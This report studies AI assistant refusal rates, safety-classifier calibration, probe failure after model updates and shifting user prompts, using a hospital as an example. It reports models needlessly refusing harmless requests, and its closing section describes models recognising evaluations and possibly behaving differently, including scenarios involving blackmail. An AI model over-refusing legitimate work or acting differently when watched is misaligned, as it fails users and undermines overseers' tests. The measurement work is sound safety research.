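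The choice of prompts matters even more. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The same model refused 15.7 per cent on FalseReject. Developers of tests like FalseReject look for prompts that provoke refusals, so refusal rates on these tests are higher than most users would experience. The hospital cannot learn from either figure how often the assistant would refuse its nurses.

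Some refusals seem to depend on single words. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 8.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen overall but 16.3 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage. If the hospital's chaplains began to use such a model, refusals could rise without any change in what users wanted.

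These benchmarks count a refusal as an error only if the request is plainly harmless. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that this standard is too narrow, because models also refuse to help people get round rules without considering whether the rule is just or the authority behind it is legitimate. For example, a nurse might ask how to get past a faulty form that will not accept a patient's allergy. The request involves breaking a rule, but refusing it could endanger the patient.

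### Whether safer models refuse more harmless requests

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they give harmful answers. This suggests that models can avoid harmful answers without refusing more harmless requests. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to only 0.2 per cent of harmful ones. Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, did badly on both measures, with rates of 40.7 and 11.7 per cent respectively.

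One study concludes that a model's refusal rate essentially does not predict its vulnerability to harmful requests. With 21 models, however, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Differences in overall quality between models can also hide a trade-off within each model.

Anthropic tested four models on their own and then with the instructions that its consumer product, claude.ai, gives them, so its figures allow a comparison within each model. Harmful answers are those that facilitated the requested harm.

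| Model | Harmful answers, alone (per cent) | Harmful answers, with instructions (per cent) | Harmless requests refused, alone (per cent) | Harmless requests refused, with instructions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

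In every model, the instructions reduced harmful answers and increased refusals of harmless requests. The increases are small, but harmless requests are usually so much more common that the added refusals may still affect more people than the drop in harmful answers. Training can involve the same tradeoff. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, on security-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A better model can reduce both errors, as the comparison between Qwen and Airavata suggests, but an operator who makes a given model more cautious should expect it to refuse more harmless requests.

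### Judging the purpose or the output

An assistant could decide whether to answer based on what the user seems to want or on what its answer would make possible. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing a celebration or building explosives.

The argument for considering the purpose is that most people have ordinary reasons for their questions, and what they say about those reasons is evidence. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who send the painkiller question have a harmful purpose. Half of the harmless senders mention that they are nurses, and 5 per cent of the harmful senders falsely say so. Among all those who say they are nurses, the share with a harmful purpose is

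(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 0.2 per cent.

This is below the 1 per cent limit calculated earlier, so the assistant should answer them. In every 1,000 senders, refusing everyone would fail 490 nurses to stop one poisoner.

However, anyone can claim to be a nurse. If harmful senders start making the claim as often as harmless ones, the share returns to 2 per cent and the claim no longer provides any evidence of intent. A system that learned from old requests will still treat it as evidence. Anthropic's reviewers saw related weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and it was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate.

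OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025, a training method that puts more weight on the model's output. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. This worked poorly when the intent was unclear, especially in fields such as biology and computer security, where a general answer can be safe but a detailed one can help an attacker. The newer method trains the model to be as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer may contain.

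A general answer also makes the system less sensitive to a change in who is asking. Keep the earlier costs, where refusing a harmless sender costs 1 and fully answering a harmful one costs 100. Suppose a general answer costs a harmless sender 0.2, because it leaves out some useful detail, and costs 5 if it goes to a harmful sender. The average costs per request are:

| Response | 0.2 per cent of senders are harmful | 2 per cent of senders are harmful |
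|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Refusal | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| General answer | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The general answer performs almost the same as the full one at first, and far better after the shift. The hospital benefits even if it doesn't notice that its users have changed.

This advantage depends on whether a useful general answer exists. A nurse who needs an exact dose gains little from a paragraph about why doses vary, so a general answer may be no better than a refusal. A verified staff login would help more. OpenAI reports that safe completions improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training, particularly for information with both good and bad uses. That is the developer's own assessment, and models still refuse some harmless requests. GPT-5 mini, from the same generation of models, refused more than a third of the FalseReject prompts in Jordan's tests.

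Judging outputs requires deciding which ones are harmful. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose for an illegal drug but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic used deliberately strict grading and flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. An addiction clinic might regard the same advice as good care.

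## Safety classifiers on unfamiliar traffic

A screening classifier is a separate model that scores each request or reply for its predicted risk of harm. The system then compares the score with a threshold. The hospital could use a guard model, a language model trained to label texts as "safe" or "unsafe". Its risk score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" when choosing between the two words. A probe needs less computation. It is a small classifier that takes the assistant's activations as input, which are the numbers the assistant computes internally as it processes a text.

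At a given threshold, a classifier's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it flags.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose the hospital's classifier has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Its developer tested it on a set in which half the requests were harmful, but only one in a thousand of the hospital's requests is. For 100,000 requests, the numbers are:

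| | Test set | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50,000 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmful requests flagged (90 per cent) | 45,000 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged (2 per cent) | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97.8 per cent | 4.3 per cent |

Neither rate changed, so the only shift is label shift, and the classifier works as well at the hospital as it did in the test. But a reviewer at the hospital will open about 22 false alarms for every real case, and may stop reading carefully.

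If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

If one request in a thousand is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent for half the flags to be right. Even if the classifier raised no false alarms in testing, the hospital would need to test it on about 3,300 harmless requests to be 95 per cent sure that the rate was below 0.09 per cent.

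### Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

The calculation assumes that both rates will be the same in the hospital as in the test, and they often aren't. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The harmful prompts included plain requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or documents that the assistant reads). The harmless prompts included general questions and emails from the energy company Enron.

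Developers usually test such a classifier by mixing all the datasets and holding out a random part, so every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, so a probe can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. It might learn, for example, that anything laid out like an Enron email is harmless. The datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier that Fomin trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 89.1 per cent of the time from raw activations and 96.6 per cent from a more detailed set of features.

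Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The developer trains the classifier on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did this for four models. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, leaving one dataset out |
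|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rises from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because the second column pools scores from 17 differently trained probes, whose scales may not match. (Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for this test.)

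The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the six datasets with their own test sets, leaving a dataset out of training lowered Llama's accuracy on it by between 1 and 25 points. On Enron's emails, the false-alarm rate was 0.8 per cent when the probe had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4 per cent when it had not. On Dolly, a set of everyday questions and instructions, the rate was only 0.4 per cent even though the probe had not trained on that dataset. If one request in a thousand were harmful and the probe caught 90 per cent of them, about 18 per cent of its flags would be correct on traffic like Dolly, but only 0.5 per cent on emails like Enron's if it had not trained on any.

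Dataset shortcuts may not cause the whole gap. Fomin found that 14 of the 50 most influential features in one version of the Llama probe lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that best identify a dataset, did not close the gap either. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause it. Leaving out a dataset also removes its particular kind of attack from the training data, so the probe is tested on unfamiliar content as well as an unfamiliar format.

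Leave-one-dataset-out results are still a better guide for the hospital than results from random splits, because the hospital's requests will not come from any of the 18 datasets. They could overstate the classifier's performance at the hospital if the public datasets resemble one another more than they resemble hospital traffic, or understate it if the hospital's requests are easier to classify.

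The fall was even larger in a 2026 competition. PAN, a yearly series of text-analysis contests, gave teams a request and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and asked them to label the reasoning safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text classifier. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test. Labelling by coin toss would score about 0.5 if the classes were equally common.

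The reasoning in the training data averaged between 40 and 56 steps and was all in one language. In the test, it averaged about five steps and was in more than 15 languages. Because length and language changed together, the result does not show which change lowered performance.

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 |
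| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

Validation overstated every method's performance, though the two methods that led on validation also led on the test. Condrey writes that the method with the best validation score did worst on the test, but two methods in this table did worse.

Condrey did better by checking separately whether the request was harmful and whether the reasoning contained a refusal, using a language model for the first check and a list of refusal phrases in 22 languages for the second. This scored 0.640, and combining it with other signals reached 0.66. Neither check depends much on the length of the reasoning, which may be why the approach transferred. The task remained hard even for the winning team, which scored 0.75.

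### Ranking and confidence

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier that ranks harmful requests above harmless ones can have a high AUROC even when its confidence does not match how often it is right.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 per cent, but its error ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 per cent across benchmarks. The first Llama-Guard's error ranged from 9.0 to 68.1 per cent. All nine models are now old, but the variation between benchmarks is still relevant.

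Calibration also depended on which model had written the replies. In one set of replies to jailbreaks, WildGuard's calibration error was 9.2 per cent for those by Qwen and 37.3 per cent for those by Koala. If the hospital replaced its assistant, the guard model's confidence could become less reliable even with the same guard and users.

When WildGuard classified the jailbreak prompts themselves, its F1 on harmful prompts was 92.8 per cent but its calibration error was 34.9 per cent. Most guard models in the study were overconfident, but if WildGuard's two figures rest on the same cases and labels, most of its calibration error here came from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8 per cent means that at most about 13 per cent of the decisions were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong decisions. At least 21 of the 34.9 points would therefore come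 from decisions that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for poor calibration. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence towards 50 per cent without changing the order of the cases or which label is more likely in each. The operator chooses the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples.

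Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. For the six guards that classify prompts, the average calibration error changed little, by −2.2 to +0.1 points. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted temperatures for six general-purpose models on half of a mixed set of items and tested them on the other half. Calibration error fell to about a sixth to a third of its original value. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a fitted temperature works well within one setting and transfers poorly to another.

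### Models that flag too much or too little

Temperature scaling would not help a hospital whose classifier blocks most harmless requests, because it doesn't change the classifier's decisions. Hu's benchmark measures such decisions by testing whether each model flags items from seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half harmful and half harmless.

| Model | Harmless items flagged (per cent) | Harmful items missed (per cent) |
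|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard model) | 3.8 | 50.2 |

The guard models' figures exclude one benchmark, on everyday morality, which the models were not built to judge. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking but missed more than half of the harmful items, so a good calibration score is not enough to choose a classifier.

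Changing the random seed hardly affected the error rates, and dropping any one benchmark never turned a model that flagged too much into one that flagged too little. However, the models answered by choosing between two lettered options, and swapping the letters reversed a model's tendency to over-flag or under-flag in four of 12 tests, all four with Gemma or OLMo. On the morality items, the swap raised OLMo's false-alarm rate from 3 to 73 per cent and cut its miss rate from 80 to 2 per cent. The tendency therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the hospital should measure both error rates again after even a small edit to the instructions.

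The rarity of harmful content also affects which model is best. Hu calculates the average penalty per item for different shares of harmful content and different penalties for a miss. If 5 per cent of items are harmful and a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the average penalty is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 0.05 for a system that flags nothing. OLMo has the lowest penalty of any model in five of the 15 combinations Hu examines, and flagging nothing would have a lower one in all five. Operators who compare classifiers for rare harms should include the option of using no classifier.

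### When the model behind the classifier changes

A probe that reads the assistant's activations can fail after the assistant is updated, even if the prompts and their correct labels stay the same, because the new version produces different activations. This is a separate problem from covariate, label or concept shift.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem by training toxicity classifiers on embeddings from two Qwen models, then altering the embeddings without retraining the classifiers. AUROC fell from 85 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72 per cent of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

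Sahoo and colleagues describe the alteration as tiny, a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise implies a turn of roughly 31 degrees for the smaller model. Each of that model's embeddings has a length of 1 and 896 coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which is enough to turn the embedding that far. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high after a classifier has stopped working, but it is poor evidence that minor updates cause classifiers to fail.

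Real updates tend to have less dramatic effects that are just as easy to miss. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later release without changing the probe or the threshold. The table shows the largest rise in false alarms, the largest fall, and an update that made little difference.

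| Update | False-alarm rate after, as a multiple of before | Detection rate (per cent) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6 to 79.1 | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8 to 36.5 | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2 to 74.1 | 0.978 to 0.977 |

In the first case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUROC hardly changed in any of the 18 tests. If an update raises every score by the same amount, more prompts end up above the threshold, but their order stays the same, so AUROC does too. In practice, the updates changed the spread of the scores as well as their average.

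The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, but most of these replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which few operators would do with a system in use. The other nine tests mostly moved between instruction-tuned versions or successive stages of training. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The fall is more dangerous than the rises because nobody complains about fewer false alarms, yet the probe also caught only half as many harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all of the first nine tests.

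Some updates do damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for harmful requests, private information and two other targets on two models. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of the tests, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43 to 54 per cent. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there, but no longer along the direction the old probe measured. Duan's results may look worse than Shire and Kim's because Duan counted probes at six fixed depths in each model, whereas Shire and Kim picked the depth that worked best before the update.

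*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) supports the more hopeful view of ranking. It reports that probes transfer from base models to "distilled" successors, which are the same models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. But Shire and Kim note that the transferred probes, at their default threshold, flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

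### Flagging whatever is unusual

Most of these classifiers learn from examples of harm, so they may miss kinds of harm that those examples don't include. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning only what safe use looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. Its system, T3, converts each prompt into embeddings with three different models. It then measures where the prompt lies relative to a reference collection, drawn from about 40,000 harmless instructions and questions, and turns these measurements into a score for how unusual the prompt is.

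For the proposal to work, harmful requests must be unusual, or T3 will miss them, and unusual requests must usually be harmful, or T3 will block ordinary users.

The evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looks. On six collections of toxic and hateful text, the better version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.963 and 0.994. But the harmful examples came from those collections, several of which consist of social media posts, while the harmless ones came from the same general sources as T3's reference prompts. A detector that flagged every social media post would also do well. This is another form of the problem Fomin identified, that a system can score well by recognising the dataset.

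T3 did much worse when harmful and harmless texts looked alike. Its two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68 on XSTest, whose harmful prompts are mostly short, everyday questions, and 0.61 and 0.73 on BeaverTails, another safety benchmark. Every method Ganguly and colleagues tested performed close to chance on pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other, often because of a slight difference in wording. They conclude that the approach fails when safe and harmful texts overlap. For the hospital, that includes any request whose harm depends on the sender's purpose, such as the question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller.

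However, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on jailbreaks disguised as a student's questions, such as a request to explain a chemical reaction for a course. This suggests that some disguises are unusual enough to detect. To show that T3 detects the harm and not the style, a test would have to include harmless questions in the same style.

The second premise is weaker. In another of the paper's experiments, the "safe" set consisted of mathematics problems, and nearly every method separated it almost perfectly from texts about philosophy, literature and cooking. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on its subject, but off-topic text is not necessarily dangerous. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals, T3 had a false-alarm rate of 22 or 25 per cent, depending on the version, when set to catch 95 per cent of harmful prompts. The rate for a small version of Llama Guard was 15 per cent.

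The same objection applies to the claim that T3 works in more than 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues trained it on English and, by their stated procedure, drew the harmless test prompts from the same general collection. A system that flagged everything written in German would therefore get an excellent score for German. The hospital would need to know how often T3 flags harmless questions from German-speaking patients.

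T3's detection rate may also fall as harmful prompts become rarer, whereas the rate for the hospital's classifier in the first example stayed at 90 per cent. Two of T3's four measurements depend on the other prompts in the same batch. T3 draws a boundary around each prompt, just wide enough to include its nearest neighbours in the batch, and checks which of the known harmless prompts fall inside. In a batch full of hateful posts, each post's neighbours are close and the boundary is tight. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, its boundary must be wider to include harmless neighbours. It may then also include known harmless prompts, which makes the harmful prompt look more ordinary.

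T3's lowest false-alarm rate on the toxic collections was 2.0 per cent, with 95 per cent detection. Even at that rate, if one request in a thousand were harmful, fewer than one in twenty of T3's flags would be correct, which is too few to justify blocking users automatically. Scoring how unusual each request is could still help the hospital decide which ones its reviewers should label first, because the old error rates are least reliable for requests unlike any it has tested.

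## Live traffic: changes over time and between groups of users

When a hospital opens its assistant to patients, the topics of the questions change, people paste in leaflets and insurance letters instead of clinical notes, and more of them want reassurance than dosing information. Topic, source domain and user intent shift together, so a rise in errors is hard to trace to any one of them.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) defines natural prompt distribution shift as a measurable difference between the prompts a model receives in use and those in its instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which a model learns from examples to follow requests. One can compare the prompts received in use with calibration data in the same way.

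Researchers often simulate a shift by calibrating on one benchmark and testing on another, which is convenient because benchmarks come with labels. But the drop in performance depends on which two benchmarks they pick. The two usually differ in author, format and selection rules, and all the prompts change at once. In live traffic, most of the old kinds of prompt keep arriving, but their shares change gradually and new kinds appear.

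### The LENS experiment

Seegmiller and Preum's framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. LENS keeps the first prompt and reply of 479,000 English conversations, from a version without toxic chats, so its results do not cover harmful requests. Each comparison has four steps:

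1. Choose a training group and a test group, such as users in Tokyo and users in California.
2. Fine-tune a base model on 5,000 or 10,000 prompts from the training group, with the replies that OpenAI's models gave.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on equally many prompts from the test group. Seegmiller and Preum call this copy the oracle.
4. Give both copies 100 other prompts from the test group, and let GPT-4o judge which reply is better.

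In 64 of the 192 settings, the training data end some months before the test prompts. In 56, the training and test users differ in when they first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent, with IP addresses as a proxy for users. In the other 72, the training and test users come from different regions, with nine regions in all. The settings share 27 training sets, and training three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each set gives 81 trained models.

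The reported total of 57,600 test prompts is 100 prompts × 192 settings × 3 base models. The total of 4.68 million training prompts counts each training set once for every setting in which it appears. The 27 sets together contain about 225,000 prompts.

### What MAUVE measures

To measure how far two groups' prompts differ, Seegmiller and Preum mainly use MAUVE, a score that other researchers designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. They take 1,000 prompts from each group, convert them into embeddings and sort these into clusters. Let P and Q be the shares of each group's prompts that fall in each cluster. MAUVE compares both with a mixture,

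R = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

as λ goes from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R), is the sum over clusters of P × ln(P/R), and it grows as the mixture describes P less well. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve,

(exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c × KL(P‖R))),

where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It is 1 for identical groups and close to 0 for groups with no cluster in common.

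A MAUVE score can be much lower than the percentage of prompts that overlap, so it should not be read as that percentage. If 80 per cent of each group's prompts fall in shared clusters, in the same proportions, and 20 per cent fall in clusters that the other group lacks, then with c = 5 the curve is a straight line from one corner to the other and MAUVE is 0.5. If the unshared portion is 60 per cent, MAUVE is 0.05. These values are close to the LENS averages for time (0.54) and region (0.05), though real differences are less tidy. Random pairs of samples from WildChat averaged 0.96.

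### What the 73 per cent counts

Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", meaning that the model trained on the other group lost an average of 73% of its head-to-head comparisons with the oracle. The figure is not a drop in accuracy or any other score.

| What changed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle (per cent) | Won (per cent) | Tied (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 |
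| User group | 0.61 | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Region | 0.05 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

On the time axis, two equally good models would each have lost about 41 per cent of comparisons, given the number of ties, so the older model's loss rate of 44 per cent is only slightly worse than parity. But losses did rise with the gap between training and test. The comparison is also a mild test of change over time, because the oracle's training data include the older months too. For a test on month 7, the oracle was trained on months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its examples came from month 7.

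The results for user groups and regions are much more one-sided. Every pair of groups was tested in both directions, so a better training set would help the oracle in one direction and hurt it in the other. GPT-4o's general habits as a judge are also an unlikely cause, since its verdicts were nearly even when the shift was over time. The oracle therefore had a real advantage on its home group's prompts, but the size of the shift does not explain it. User groups differed less than time periods by MAUVE, yet the loss rate was twice as high. A model trained on Tokyo's prompts and tested on California's had a loss rate of 77 per cent at a MAUVE of 0.54, which was also the average MAUVE between time periods.

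Heavy users may be part of the explanation. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts but noticed that high-volume users repeatedly send the same template with small changes. If one person's variations are in both the training and the test data, the oracle was trained on prompts almost identical to those in its test. Their two sample prompts from Pennsylvania both ask for scripts about college sport and may well come from one user. Splitting the data by user would test this. LENS also lacks a control for the loss rate, such as two models trained on separate random samples of the same group.

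These models are small and learned to follow instructions from a few thousand prompts written by one group. A general assistant has learned from a far wider mix, and LENS does not estimate how much worse it becomes when its users change. A model can also lose a comparison without making an error, because the judge considered depth, creativity and detail as well. The warning matters most to a hospital that fine-tunes a small model on one department's questions and then offers it to another department.

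### How people's prompts change

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show the contrast between groups. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, while earlier ones were more casual.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, studied the same collection in more detail. They used a fine-tuned language model to split 211,414 requests from 18,964 users into four parts: the task itself, supporting context such as a pasted article, any role given to the model, and the remaining phrasing. To study changes over time, they focused on 2,092 users who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks.

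In their first conversations, these users mostly typed a bare request or two. By the twentieth conversation, many more requests included context. Each user's phrasing also became more consistent. The difference between consecutive requests kept falling, to well below the level Zhu and colleagues found when they shuffled the same user's requests into random order.

If the hospital collected its calibration data in the first week, it would have too many questions without attached documents and too few with them, even if the same staff kept using the assistant for the same work. It should also sample across many users, because a thousand prompts from twenty people with fixed habits contain much less information than a thousand from different people.

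New models also changed how users phrased their prompts. When a new version of GPT-4 arrived in WildChat, the variety of expressions fell to a new low, even in prompts to an older GPT-3.5 model that had not changed. Variety rose sharply after another model replacement around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the replies, so their results don't show whether risk changed along with the prompts.

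### Test prompts and live prompts

A safety test can predict behaviour in live use only if its prompts are representative of live ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this among the minimum requirements for such a test, but says that testers usually curate a set of adversarial prompts. These differ from ordinary requests in style and in the proportion that are harmful. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most tests also don't account for who is asking and why.

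Test prompts taken from real traffic match the style of live use, but may not match its mix of harmful and harmless prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six test sets for a safety filter, built mainly from a company's live traffic. They consist of harmful cases that the filter had missed and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged, with some harmless cases written to fill gaps. Between 45 and 70 per cent of each set is harmful. Such sets are useful for improving the filter, but they overstate the share of flags that would be correct in live use.

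OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" have a similar bias. They contain difficult real conversations, many of which earlier models handled badly, so error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average traffic, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how large the difference is. The table gives GPT-5.4's rates of disallowed replies in live use and on the hard prompts.

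| Category | Live traffic (per 100,000 replies) | Hard prompts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0 |

No single factor converts one column to the other. The rate on hard prompts was about 60 times the live rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times the live rate for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, failures occurred in live traffic but not on the hard prompts. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1 to 2.9 per cent on the hard prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in live use.

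Hard prompts are still necessary because small random samples seldom contain rare harms. At the live rate for violence, a random sample of 520 replies would contain no violent ones 93 per cent of the time. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a test of 520 prompts that produces no harm lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23 per cent.

### When a model recognises a test

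A difference in style matters more if the model can detect it and behave differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, and 5.38 per cent of live conversations. The cues in its reasoning were mostly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

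Those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found lower values, from 0.76 to 0.89, for 12 models on 746 transcripts. Its examples of real use came from public chats and coding sessions, which may be harder to tell from tests than ordinary ChatGPT traffic is. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families tested, so recognition seems to be improving.

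Both studies asked the model directly whether it was being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead used a probe, which separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe may only be detecting which dataset a prompt came from, as safety classifiers can, and the result does not show that the models behave differently on the two kinds of prompt.

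Unprompted reasoning is more direct evidence of whether a model thinks it is being tested. Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, and found that it stated in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, depending on the group of tests. In live traffic, it did so in 0.018 per cent of cases. The model may think it is being tested more often than this, because it may not write down everything that influences it.

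Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but found only modest effects on what it did. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations.

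If a model recognizes a test, the result can be biased in either direction. The model may behave well because its output is likely to be checked, or badly because nothing real seems to be at stake. For the hospital, this concern is greatest with staged emergencies and deception tests. It is smaller with a plain question about a dose, which looks much the same in a test as on a ward.

### Building tests from real traffic

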